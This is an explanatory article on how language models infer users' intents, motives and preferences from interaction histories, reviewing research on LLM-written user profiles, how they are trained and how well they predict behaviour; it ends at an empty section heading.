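# How language models infer what users want from their interaction histories

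## Why is it hard to tell what people want from what they do?

Websites, apps and operating systems record what each person does with them, such as the pages they open, the songs they skip, the things they buy and the messages they type. This record is called an interaction history. Companies have long used interaction histories to predict what a person will click or buy next. Since about 2023, researchers have also given these histories to large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. The researchers ask the models to describe what the person is like, what they are trying to do and why.

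People can do the same thing for different reasons, so a record of what they did may not show what they want. Suppose a job site records that a user opened forty job adverts after midnight and applied for none of them. She may want a new job but be too tired to write applications. She may be happy where she is and want to know what other firms pay before she asks for a raise. She could also be frightened by recent layoffs at her company, looking on behalf of her brother, or researching an article about the labour market. The log would be the same in each case, but she would need different help. For example, a reminder to apply would be useful if she were too tired to apply that night, but a nuisance if she were researching an article.

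A system that only has to predict what she will open tomorrow night can ignore all this. It can show her forty more adverts, and she will probably open some.

### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) named this difficulty. An inversion problem arises when the real goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour. Kleinberg et al. think this is the usual situation with data about people, and that engineers usually treat it as ordinary prediction.

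Their main illustration is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and reorders food accordingly. The manufacturer earns money only if owners stay satisfied, so it has no incentive to make them overeat. The pantry never runs out of milk, and it finds new foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, and used to manage it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The owner eats whatever Doritos the pantry stocks, so it orders larger bags, and then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The pantry predicts the owner's eating very well but misses their preference for fewer Doritos, even though the manufacturer promised it would learn their preferences.

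*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips and a host who has to decide whether to refill it. The paper models the same problem mathematically for someone scrolling through posts or videos. The user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. Sessions can grow longer because the deliberate self is finding more that is worth seeing, which leaves the user better off, or because the impulsive self controls more of the steps, which can leave the user worse off. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell which is happening, even when, as in this model, its only aim is its users' well-being.

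More data alone would not reveal what people want, because interpreting behaviour requires an account of how mental states produce it. Kleinberg et al. compare the problem to sonar. A submarine commander has only the times that sound takes to return, and can convert them into distances because physicists know how fast sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Without the physics, more pings would only add more times to the list. Clicks also need a theory to interpret them, but this is easier to miss because a click seems to show directly what someone wants. Similarly, ten more years of eating records would improve the pantry's forecasts but would not show whether the owner wants the Doritos.

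More data of the same kind may not reveal what people want, but other kinds of data do help. Clicking is fairly automatic, while finishing an article or writing a comment takes more thought, so many clicks with few comments are a reason to doubt that people value the content. A small survey of what people say they want can also help interpret a much larger log of their behavior. Inferences about what people want can be useful even when they're imperfect. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click the top search results partly because of their position, and search engineers improved their rankings by accounting for this. Similarly, a pantry system would improve if it allowed for several possible motives for choosing Doritos, even if it did so for no other food.

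### An audit of Facebook

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) reports a real-world audit of two Facebook algorithms: Feed, which ranks posts from a user's friends, and People You May Know, which ranks possible new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people said they scroll through posts quickly and decide more slowly whom to befriend. Snap decisions tend to favour people like oneself more than careful decisions do, so Feed, which learns from scrolling, should pick up more of that favouritism than People You May Know.

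In the United States, 662 users shared their screens on a video call while an interviewer went through the first sixty posts in their feeds. The users rated each friend's post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see it), and the interviewer noted the friend's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher on average, although users did not favour these friends in their ratings. Interviewers similarly reviewed the first sixty suggested friends for 436 of the users, and the researchers found no detectable gap. They repeated the audit with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found a gap of 1.11 places in the feed. The Indian sample was too small to rule out a modest gap in friend suggestions.

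In the American data, a difference of one place in sixty was enough to put own-race posts from the least wanted quarter about level with other-race posts from the next quarter up.

So Feed's order departs from what its users say they want, with a bias that their own ratings don't show. The audit provides weaker evidence about the cause because, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, the two algorithms differ in more than the speed of the behaviour they learn from. The questions differed too: for suggested friends, users rated how familiar the person was, not how much they wanted the connection. Haste is a plausible but unproven cause, and a laboratory experiment comes closer to isolating its effect. In it, 981 people picked films recommended by strangers, whose names the researchers had assigned at random. Participants favoured recommenders from their own group by 3.1 percentage points when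 they had five minutes and a racing clock, and by 1.4 points when they had fifteen minutes. An algorithm that learned from the rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher, compared with about one place higher for the unhurried choices. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favouritism in the choices at either speed, but the algorithms that learned from those choices still showed it, and more strongly after the rushed ones.

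### Intent, motive, preference and welfare

"What people want" covers several things, and a system can be right about one while it is wrong about another.

An intent is what a person is trying to achieve with an action or a session. The woman on the job site, for example, might intend to compare salaries. A motive is the longer-lasting reason behind the intent, such as a fear of falling behind her friends or a wish to move closer to her parents. A system could guess her intent correctly and show her a useful table of salaries, but then mistake her fear for ambition and recommend jobs she has no chance of getting.

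Economists and psychologists use "preference" differently. In the economists' tradition of revealed preference, a person prefers whatever she chooses. Kleinberg et al. use the word to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure this exactly. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, point to Netflix users, who tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. A recommender that follows what they stream matches their revealed preferences but may not match what they would choose more deliberately. The watch list is not obviously a better guide to what they want, though, because someone who enjoys a silly programme in the evening has not necessarily made a mistake.

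Welfare is what is good for a person, whether or not she would choose it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes it from her instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, and the preferences she would have if she were rational and well informed. Following instructions literally can harm the person who gave them, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. People also want things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. And people who have had little all their lives often learn to want little, so a system that faithfully serves their wants also helps keep them in that position. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click a link without benefiting from it and without the choice reflecting her values.

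### Why the problem is ill-posed

Inferring what people want from what they do is what mathematicians call an ill-posed problem, because it has more than one solution. Several motives can produce the same behaviour, and seeing that behaviour again doesn't show which one is behind it, just as being told repeatedly that two numbers add up to ten doesn't show which two they are. Morewedge and colleagues describe readers who open sports and entertainment news in the evening. They may simply prefer it, but the same clicks could come from readers who care more about the economy but are too tired for it after work, feel unsure that they understand it, or have friends with whom sport is the easier subject.

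People nonetheless solve problems like this all the time. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and starts to run the other way. An onlooker might suppose that she has changed her mind about where she is going, that she has just posted a letter and is rushing to her next errand, or that she is erratic. On this account, the onlooker combines the prior and the likelihood of each explanation. The prior is the explanation's probability before considering what this woman did. The likelihood is the probability that she would turn and run if the explanation were true. A good explanation needs both to be reasonably high.

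A frightened employee would be about as likely to produce the midnight log, with its forty adverts and no application, as a contented one who is preparing to ask for a raise. Because the likelihoods are close, the log barely separates the two, and any verdict has to rely on the prior. Baker and colleagues say that such inferences require strong prior knowledge. Their experiments tested whether the model's inferences matched those of human onlookers watching animated figures in simple mazes, where the possible goals were few and visible. There is no such short list of goals for a person at a keyboard.

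Computer scientists face the same problem when they try to make machines infer a person's goals from observed behaviour. They call it degeneracy, meaning that many different goals would make that behaviour the best choice. Gabriel, citing work by Armstrong and Mindermann, adds that reliable inference may be impossible without controversial assumptions about how rational people are.

### What language models added

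Recommender systems before 2023 mostly did not try to infer users' motives. *User Modeling in the Era of Large Language Models* (Tan and Jiang, 2023) traces the main line of development. A widely used method, matrix factorisation, starts from a large table with a row for every user, a column for every item and an entry wherever a user has interacted with an item. It finds a short list of numbers for each user and each item, chosen so that a user's list closely matches the lists of items that user has interacted with. It then recommends new items whose lists match the user's well. Each list is called an embedding, and people cannot interpret its numbers directly. Later systems used neural networks and took account of the order of events, but much of the work still aimed to predict the next click or purchase. The embedding of the woman on the job site might be close to those of other people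 who read adverts at night and never apply, but no number in it stands for fear.

Older systems could also use text. Tan and Jiang mention one that predicted users' age, gender and education from their searches. But each such task typically needed its own model and labelled examples, whereas a language model can take on many of them from written instructions.

A language model can read the adverts a person clicked, while a system that works from item numbers receives only the numbers. The model may detect that all forty adverts are in one distant town, or that none pays more than a trainee's wage. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) gives the example of films, where a model can use what it has learned about directors, actors and cultural trends without anyone building a database of those facts. This extra evidence can make some explanations for the midnight log much less likely,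 for example if the adverts are all for nurses in her brother's town.

A language model has also learned from a great deal of writing about why people do things. Instead of an embedding, it can produce a profile of the user in ordinary language, which the user could in principle read and correct. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways engineers use these abilities. Some let the language model make the recommendations itself, while others have it infer preferences and intentions from the user's history and pass them to a conventional recommender.

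The knowledge of human motives that a language model has absorbed is a prior, and it contains nothing about the particular user. There are two competing views of how this prior affects the problem of inferring what people want from what they do.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly addresses the inversion problem and argues that a language model can infer why people act from what they do, if it connects many observations. Someone who does administrative chores may be overcommitted if she has also just volunteered for extra duties. If she has left several urgent tasks unfinished, the same chores look more like procrastination. A perceptive friend reasons this way, and a language model may have the background knowledge to do the same because it was trained on an enormous amount of what perceptive people have written.

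Sceptics point out that sound obeys the same laws around every submarine, while people do the same thing for different reasons. A general knowledge of motives may therefore yield only the most common reason. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that models can produce conclusions that sound deep and plausible but are unsupported. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) credit language models with "rich priors over human beliefs and decision-making patterns". Yet when they had a model infer a single profile of each of 46 online shoppers from their browsing, then estimate their personality traits from it, the estimates missed the shoppers' own scores by an average of 0.945 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving every shopper the published population average missed by only 0.836. The researchers blame stereotypes, such as taking every careful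 shopper for an anxious introvert. They reduced the error to 0.762 by making the model write seven competing interpretations and keep its estimates closer to the population average where it had little evidence.

Both views can explain why a model given the midnight log writes "she is afraid of losing her job". The hopeful view is that the model compared the motives that fit the log and chose the likeliest one for her. The sceptical view is that it repeated the most familiar story about people who read job adverts at night, and would have written the same about the journalist.

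## How does a language model turn an interaction history into a written profile?

Engineers make many of the decisions that shape a profile before the language model writes it. A raw history consists mostly of user numbers, item numbers and times, and can cover years. *UserGPT Technical Report* (Xuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba that reads up to ten years of records of shopping, travel bookings and food deliveries, and reduces an average history of 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a summary of about 1,200.

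Here is a much shorter, invented history from an app that sells goods and shows videos.

| Time | Event | Text that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 7 March, 09:10 | played video 4417 for 14 minutes | "Sourdough for beginners" |
| Sat 7 March, 09:31 | bought item 60218 for £16 | "Proving basket 25 cm, perfect for busy mums" |
| Tue 10 March, 23:40 | played video 8820 for 6 seconds | "I quit my job to open a bakery" |
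| Wed 11 March, 23:52 | searched | "sourdough starter smells of acetone" |
| Sat 14 March, 08:50 | played video 4431 for 22 minutes | "Why your loaf is dense" |
| Sat 14 March, 09:20 | bought item 71190 for £19 | "Dinosaur raincoat, age 5–6" |

### From log to profile

Engineers first decide which events to keep. At Google, Christakopoulou, Lalama and colleagues kept a view only if it lasted a minimum number of minutes and a separate model predicted that the user was satisfied with it (*Large Language Models for User Interest Journeys*, 2023). That rule would delete the six-second play on 10 March, which was probably a misclick but could also be the only trace of what this user is hoping for. Filters remove evidence of hesitation along with mistakes. For example, a job site that kept only applications would delete all forty adverts from the midnight log.

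The system then replaces item numbers with text, usually a title and sometimes a genre, a price or a place. Sellers write titles to attract buyers, so a title can be misleading about who bought the item. Xuan and colleagues give the example of "wet wipes for pregnant women", which anyone might buy, but which can lead a model to conclude that the buyer is pregnant. They trained a small language model to cut each title down to a core noun and at most three attributes. In the invented log, it might shorten the second title to "proving basket, 25 cm", so that the profile doesn't describe the user as a busy mum because of the seller's wording. Shortening titles also discards some weak evidence, since pregnant women presumably buy wipes with that label more often than other people do.

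Other titles contain too little information. For example, "Ocean View Luxury Suite" gives no location, so Alibaba's system looks the room up and adds that it belongs to a budget hotel on Hailing Island in Guangdong. With these details, which were missing from the log, the stay looks thrifty rather than extravagant.

The next step is to group the events, because people do several things in the same week. Alibaba's system sorts events by source and type of action, then by day for recent events and by month or year for older ones. Within each period it counts the events in each category, such as electronics or baby goods, and keeps only the categories with the most events. Four of the five remaining events in the invented log concern bread, so this step might drop the raincoat. Grouping by month would also lose the timing of the Saturday-morning events and the late-night search. Grouping by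 topic can separate observations that explain one another. For example, a model can recognise Zhao and colleagues' overcommitted volunteer only if it sees her chores and her new duties together.

Finally the model receives the groups and a prompt. Suppose that the raincoat and the dates survived, and that the prompt simply asks for a description of the user and what matters to them. The model might write the following profile, in which the words in italics come from the model and the rest from the log:

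> *She* is learning to make sourdough, *which helps her unwind from a demanding job*. *She* watches bread videos on Saturday mornings, has bought a proving basket and is trying to fix *her* starter and a dense loaf. *She is the mother of a* five- or six-year-old *who loves dinosaurs, and she wants healthier food for her family.*

The log does not record the user's sex. The raincoat may be for a nephew, and it may have been the only one left in his size. Even "trying to fix a dense loaf" goes slightly beyond the evidence, since people watch such videos before they have baked anything. The model added all of the motives. Someone who wanted to save money or dreamed of opening a bakery could have left the same log, and the one event that hinted at a bakery was removed in the first step.

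A stricter prompt would help the model avoid unsupported inferences. Xuan and colleagues instruct their model to require several independent signals for each attribute and to write "Unknown" when the evidence is ambiguous. They also warn it that buying baby wipes once does not prove there is a baby.

Even so, their sample profile of a simulated shopper seems to omit a child. The log includes nappies for baby girls in 2018, a boys' jacket in 2019, a search for a primary-school bag in 2020 and a junior high school maths textbook in 2025. The profile mentions only "a daughter at Primary School". The nappies could have been for her, but she would have been about two when the shopper searched for the schoolbag. The bag and the textbook suggest an older child, although the paper abridges both the log and the profile, so the missing parts may explain them.

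Rereading years of history to add one day of events is wasteful. Xuan and colleagues propose, but do not test, giving the model its previous summary and the recent events, and asking for a new summary. The system would update immediately after an important event, such as a change of address, and otherwise perhaps weekly. With this method, the model may treat its earlier guesses as evidence. If the bread-maker buys running shoes in April, the model will read about them alongside "wants healthier food for her family" from the previous summary, and may treat health as an established motive. The new summary will also lack any earlier event that the previous one left out, unless the system goes back to the log.

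An assistant can read the profile as text and use it to tailor an answer. For example, it could explain black holes in technical terms to someone whose profile mentions a physics career, and use an analogy for someone else. A recommender more often needs an embedding, so another model converts the profile into one. Users could delete a word such as "mother" from the text profile, but they can't find it in the embedding.

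### Naming interests with a prompt

Google's 2023 system is an early example of prompting a model to write user profiles. Christakopoulou and colleagues wanted to describe "interest journeys", which are lasting interests, needs or goals such as learning the ukulele. They surveyed users of an online platform, sending the survey to about 12,000 people. Two thirds of those who replied had recently used the platform to pursue something they valued, and about eight in ten of these had been doing so for more than a month. In interviews, people described their interests very specifically. One first said "gardening" and eventually "designing hydroponic systems for small spaces". Someone who gardened indoors had no use for greenhouse designs for cold climates.

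The researchers therefore grouped each person's history separately. Their program gives every item a set of weighted terms, taken from sources such as its title, its description and the searches that led people to it. It goes through the history in order and compares each item with the existing groups using cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 (no shared terms) to 1 (identical weightings). An item joins the closest group if their similarity is at least 0.1, and otherwise starts a new group. Finally, the program discards groups with only one item.

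The threshold partly determines how many interests a person appears to have. At 0.05, one set of items formed a single group about public transport. At 0.1, the same items split into separate groups about public transport in general, transport in London, and video games that simulate transport.

To test the grouping, the researchers mixed pairs of playlists and had the program separate them. It recovered 82% of the items that belonged together, while two methods that used the same groups for every user recovered 29% and 16%. But on real histories, about 40% of a user's items were not grouped with any others, and the program discards those.

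A language model, LaMDA, then read the titles in each group and named the group. For example, it named three titles about Philippine seas and ships "Philippine Maritime History". The most adaptable version learned from fewer than a hundred collections that expert editors had named. The names were better when the model was given one group at a time than when it had to find the interests in the whole history.

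"Better" here means closer in meaning to the names that people had given to playlists and collections or, for real histories, to the titles of the items. No user judged the names of their own journeys. This scoring favours names that stay close to the log, which discourages invented motives but also means that the names rarely include a reason for the interest. For the invented user, the system might write "sourdough for beginners" without a reason, which would still be enough for them to ask for more or fewer bread videos.

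### Training without a correct answer

Training could teach a model to write better profiles, but it usually needs correct answers. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) explains why these are hard to provide for profiles. A system that predicts purchases can learn from what the person bought next, but there are many valid ways to summarise a person. "Follows bread tutorials for beginners" and "has taken up baking at weekends" are both fair descriptions of the invented user. If the training data contained only one of them, the model would learn that the other was a mistake. Whoever wrote the correct answers would also have to know what each user wanted, which is what the profile is supposed to work out.

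BLUE uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write user profiles. The model writes a group of profiles for each user, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Because training compares the profiles with each other, it doesn't need a correct one. Each profile's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three profiles earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, their advantages are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the model becomes more likely to write profiles like the third and less likely to write profiles like the first.

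The reward has two parts. In one, the model reads its own profile and tries to pick the user's next item from a list, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if not. In the other, an embedding model converts the profile into numbers, and the reward rises as these get closer to the numbers for the item the user chose next and further from those for other items. The system calculates this second part once for the profile alone and once for the profile with the user's last ten interactions. The resulting profiles led to better recommendations than the other profiles they were compared with in most of the researchers' tests.

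Neither part checks whether the profile is true. If the bread-maker next buys a child's lunchbox, also for the nephew, the profile "mother of a five-year-old" will probably get a higher reward than "once bought a child's raincoat". Over many users, a stereotype that is usually right can get a good reward even though it misdescribes some of them.

In *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead reward profiles for how they relate to the log. One language model condenses each day's events into short notes about what the user was trying to do, called intent memories. Another sorts these into several personas. Each persona has a label, some descriptions and a list of the memories that support it, so a reader can trace a statement back to its evidence. On logs from a large Korean online service, the models turned an average of 291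 events into 84 memories and then about five personas.

Three main scores make up the reward:

- Cohesion is high when the memories behind a persona resemble one another and differ from the user's other memories. The program computes it from embeddings as (*m* − *λs*) + (*m* − *c*), where *m* is the average similarity between memories in the group, *s* is the standard deviation of those similarities, *λ* sets the penalty for uneven groups, and *c* is the average similarity to memories outside the group.
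- Fit to evidence is a language model's estimate of how many of the memories support the persona.
- Truthfulness is a language model's estimate of how directly the memories support the label and each description.

The system gets smaller rewards for forming groups of a sensible size and for using most of the user's memories. The reward for using memories reaches its maximum at 70%, so the system can leave out the other 30% without a penalty.

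After training on 500 users of the Korean service, the model scored 0.893 out of 1 for truthfulness. Given the same prompt but not this training, Claude 4.5 scored 0.769 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.725. Claude matched the trained model on fit to evidence, so a persona can fit its evidence well and still overstate it. One user's persona was "Practical homemaker and household manager" before training and "Household shopper with frequent Costco use" afterwards. The new label describes where the person shops instead of assigning them a family role.

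Training on all the rewards together improved both truthfulness and prediction. When the researchers removed the reward for truthfulness, the truthfulness score fell to 0.840, but the personas still predicted users' next actions almost as well. A reward for prediction alone, like BLUE's, may therefore do little to discourage overstatement.

The truthfulness score can miss errors because the judge checks the persona against the memories, which are a language model's interpretation of the raw log, and not against the log itself. If a memory wrongly records that the user was shopping for her son, a persona that calls her a mother will look well supported. The judge in the final tests, GPT-5.1, may also accept unsupported guesses if it makes the same assumptions as the models that wrote the personas.

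### Extracting intent from screen actions

Researchers can sometimes check a model's description of a single task against a known correct answer, which they can't do with a profile. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of people carrying out tasks on websites and Android phones. The people had received their tasks in writing, so each recording comes with a statement of what the person was trying to do. A typical recording has five to seven steps, each with a screenshot and an action such as a click.

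The researchers, mostly at Google, wanted a model small enough to run on a phone, so that screenshots would not have to leave the device. Small models did poorly when they had to interpret a whole recording at once, so the researchers split the work between two models.

The summariser describes one step at a time, with the previous and next steps for context. It lists the relevant details on the screen and what the user did. When the researchers asked for short summaries, it left out important details, and when they asked for full ones, it speculated about the user's purpose. They solved this by having it put its guesses in a separate field called "speculative intent", which they then deleted.

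The second model reads all the summaries and writes the intent. The researchers trained it on summaries paired with the true intents, and at first it learned to make up details. For example, if the summaries of a flight booking omit the destination but the true intent includes it, the model learns to supply a destination even when the summaries don't give one. To prevent this, the researchers used a large language model to delete from each true intent in the training data anything that its summaries did not contain.

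The results were scored with BiFact, a metric that uses a language model to split the true intent and the predicted one into separate facts. For example, if the true intent is to book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday, and the model writes "book a cheap flight to Los Angeles", two of the three predicted facts are correct ("cheap" is wrong), so precision is 2/3. Two of the three true facts appear in the prediction (Friday is missing), so recall is also 2/3. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

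| Model and method | F1, websites | F1, Android |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B), prompt only | 0.659 | 0.594 |
| Same small model, trained on whole recordings | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| Same small model, two stages | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Large model (Gemini 1.5 Pro), prompt only | 0.730 | 0.634 |

The two-stage method clearly helped the small model on websites. The small model's lead over the large one is less certain, because BiFact scores vary by about 0.016 when the researchers repeat the scoring. The models date from 2024, and newer small ones may need less help. Cleaning the training answers raised precision on websites from 0.756 to 0.814 and lowered recall from 0.773 to 0.746, so the model invented less but left out a little more.

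Because the method has two stages, the researchers could see where errors arose. On the website recordings, the summaries missed 16% of the true facts, and the second model dropped 18% of the rest. Of the facts in the final intents, 8% were not in any summary. The others were, but a fifth of them were not part of the true intent.

These results concern only intent, not motive, since someone who books a flight to Los Angeles because a researcher asked them to has no motive for the trip. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that even intent can be ambiguous, because a person may choose a flight for its price or its departure time. In an earlier study they cite, the intents that different people wrote for the same recording matched in only 80% of cases for websites and 76% for phones.

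### Commercial systems in 2026

Alibaba designed UserGPT for commercial use, but Xuan and colleagues report no results from live use. They tested it on simulated shoppers because privacy and secrecy prevented them from getting real histories covering many years and several platforms. The model had to infer 18 attributes, such as life stage, occupation and the ages of any children. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the same model before training. Qwen3.6-Plus, a leading general-purpose model from Alibaba, scored about the same as UserGPT. UserGPT did worst on questions about the household, at 60%.

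The 73% is hard to interpret for two reasons. The training labels came from the kind of crude rules that UserGPT is meant to replace, such as counting people as married if they mention having children, and the researchers kept training examples only when the model's answer agreed with the rule. For the test, at least five experts reviewed each question, and the researchers removed any that even one expert found ambiguous, which would have excluded the woman with the forty job adverts.

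*ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in live use at DiDi, a ride-hailing company. DiDi's software matches passengers with drivers every two seconds, using predictions of whether the driver will accept and whether either side will cancel. People differ a great deal in these choices. One passenger with 50 orders never cancelled when the driver was four to six minutes away and always cancelled when the driver was more than eight minutes away. But most passengers leave too few records for a profile of their own. In the Brazilian city where DiDi ran its live test, 96% of passengers had 30 or fewer orders over 38 days.

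ProfiLLM therefore describes groups of users. A language model with 27 analysis tools studied the city's records and wrote rules that sort its 348,464 users into 96 groups, or about 3,600 people per profile. When the researchers tried individual profiles instead, predictions of passenger cancellations became 14% less accurate. The drawback of grouping is that the passenger with the eight-minute limit gets the description of a whole group.

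For each group, the model writes five candidate profiles. Each includes a rule that a computer can check, such as that these drivers accept rides that pay at least a certain amount per kilometre and start within two kilometres. The system adds the rule's predictions to those of DiDi's existing model and measures whether accuracy improves. It then shows the language model the errors and asks for a better version, up to three times. When the researchers used well-written profiles from several strong language models without selecting them by accuracy, some predictions got worse, by as much as 7.6% for whether a trip would be completed.

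The system converts the 96 profiles into embeddings in advance, so no language model runs while passengers wait. Looking up the right ones takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond. The first set of profiles for the city cost about $55 to produce, and a refresh costs about $5.

In a 14-day live comparison with the old system, the total value of rides rose by 0.47%, the share of orders completed rose by 0.33%, and the share that passengers cancelled before any driver accepted fell by 0.82%. The gain in ride value was far smaller than the 4% gain over a simpler baseline in DiDi's simulator, though small percentages matter to a company with millions of orders a day. The live comparison tested the whole new system, so it does not separate the effect of the profiles' wording from the effect of sorting people into 96 groups.

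## Do written profiles predict behaviour better than the records behind them?

DiDi chose its profiles by how much they improved the company's predictions, and most researchers judge profiles in a similar way. They hide a user's latest actions, write a profile from the earlier ones, and have a system use it to rank the items the user might choose next. This method doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the profile, unlike studies that ask people whether they recognise themselves in their profiles, such as one with listeners of the music service Deezer.

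A common score is recall at 10, the share of the hidden items that appear in the top ten of the ranking. If the bread-maker's next four purchases were flour, a lunchbox, a kettle and a scarf, and only the flour and the kettle were in the top ten, recall at 10 would be 0.5. Many tests hide only one item per user, so the score is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the top ten.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare because the tests rank different numbers of items. For BLUE, Tan and colleagues rank the hidden item among 99 random ones, so random guessing would give a recall at 10 of 0.10. In *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2024) rank more than 10,000 films and programmes, so guessing would give a recall at 20 of only about 0.002.

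### Profiles against raw histories

All the information a profile contains about the user comes from the history. The profile can still improve predictions if the system that reads it makes poor use of a long list of events, or if the language model adds useful general knowledge when it writes the profile.

*Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation* (Dai, Zhou and Joachims, 2024) made an early comparison using 300 users of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. One language model summarised each user's tastes and another made predictions from the summary. For picking which of two films the user had watched or had rated higher, the summaries worked about as well as the ratings. The ratings worked better for predicting an exact score from a long history. The model often quoted film titles in the summaries despite being told not to, so the summaries were not fully independent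 of the raw record. One summary, for example, amounts to a list of films the user rated highly and a list of films they did not.

Gao and colleagues trained a model to write profiles that lead to good recommendations, and compared the profiles with the raw item descriptions behind them. They used Amazon reviews, with four items of history per user and a fifth to predict. For films and television, an embedding model reached a recall at 20 of 0.076 when it read the raw descriptions, but only 0.054 when it read an untrained model's profiles. Training both the profile writer and the embedding model raised the score to 0.097, while an embedding model trained on the raw descriptions reached 0.101. The profiles therefore still predicted slightly less well than the raw descriptions, and much less well when the researchers limited them to 64 tokens (0.060).

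People and GPT-4 also read the texts and guessed which of two films each of 450 users watched next. People were right 57% of the time with the raw descriptions, 55% with untrained profiles and 59% with trained ones, but these differences could easily be due to chance. They guessed faster with the profiles, taking about 29 seconds per guess instead of 35.

More recent results depend on which type of model uses the profile. The table compares full histories with BLUE's profiles in two tests by Tan and colleagues. In the first, an embedding model ranks 100 items and is scored by recall at 10. In the second, a language model picks the next item from a list and is scored by its share of correct picks.

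| Data | Embedding model: full history | Embedding model: profile | Language model: full history | Language model: profile | Language model: profile and last ten items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon clothing | 0.175 | 0.266 | 0.438 | 0.432 | 0.557 |
| Amazon books | 0.256 | 0.466 | 0.592 | 0.582 | 0.669 |
| Amazon electronics | 0.209 | 0.250 | 0.515 | 0.425 | 0.545 |
| Amazon sports | 0.254 | 0.368 | 0.556 | 0.452 | 0.592 |
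| Google local reviews | 0.242 | 0.367 | 0.221 | 0.351 | 0.510 |

The small embedding model did better with the profile than with the full history on every dataset, which suggests that it cannot use a long list of items well. The language model, which could read the list directly, did better with the profile alone only on the Google reviews, where the histories were longest. A profile plus the last ten items beat the full history on all five datasets. Profiles alone were much worse than full histories for predicting ratings. For books, the language model's predictions were off by an average of 0.86 stars with the full history and 1.54 with the profile, probably because the history includes the user's past ratings.

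*APeB* (2026), a test of shopping agents, also suggests that stronger models need less help. Replacing raw histories with preferences that a model had extracted from them modestly improved the results of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3, but not those of GPT-5.2. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) reports that profiles have a large advantage in predicting whether a message will persuade a particular person. Predictions based on the latest 10 to 500 records were substantially worse, and they deteriorated as more records were added. But the profile system first selects the relevant records, so its advantage may come more from that selection than from the written profile.

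### Embedding-based recommenders and new users

Conventional recommenders learn from the behaviour of thousands of other people, which a profile of one person leaves out. Dai and colleagues found that their summaries competed best with matrix factorisation when there was little history to learn from. Matrix factorisation improved greatly once it had other users' ratings, which their language models, given no further training, could not use.

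Training has narrowed the gap. On Amazon books, Gao and colleagues' profiles beat every conventional system they tested, with a recall at 20 of 0.438 against 0.424 for the best of them, but on films and television they scored lower, at 0.097 against 0.108. Tan and colleagues trained systems separately on each of their five datasets. The version of BLUE that combines profiles with recent items had an average recall at 10 of 0.524, against 0.579 for the best conventional recommender. On NDCG, which gives more credit when the hidden item ranks higher, the two were about level, at 0.330 for BLUE and 0.328 for the best conventional recommender.

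Profiles did better when the items were unfamiliar. A conventional recommender needs past interactions to learn a useful embedding for an item, whereas a language model can read the description of a film that nobody has watched. When Gao and colleagues cut their training data in steps to a thousandth of its size, the conventional systems deteriorated sharply and the profile-based one much less. Tan and colleagues trained several systems on clothing only and tested them on the other four datasets, where BLUE beat the conventional recommenders every time. For books, its recall at 10 was 0.500 against 0.371. But the same embedding model reached 0.465 with just the last ten items as text, so most of that lead did not come from the profiles.

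For users with short histories, the evidence mostly favours profiles, but the gains can be small. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026), which writes profiles for user simulators, found that profiles scored about 0.62 and raw histories of five items about 0.60. *PersonaFactor* (2026) sorts a user's preferences into separate factors and selects those that suit the question. Its advantage over retrieving raw records was clearest for short histories, and extra history added little after the first few items. At DiDi, however, profiles of individual passengers did worse than profiles of groups. A model's general knowledge may add less to a record of pick-up times and distances than to a list of films.

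Tests with random alternatives probably overstate how well all these systems predict behaviour. If the hidden item is a bread tin and the other 99 include a phone case and a tennis racket, the fact that the user bakes is enough to identify it. *APeB* replaced the random alternatives with products that the user had also looked at. The language models then lost most of their lead over a conventional recommender, and the differences among the language models largely disappeared. Choosing among five bread tins depends more on what the user cares about, and the models did it poorly.

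### Swapping in other people's records

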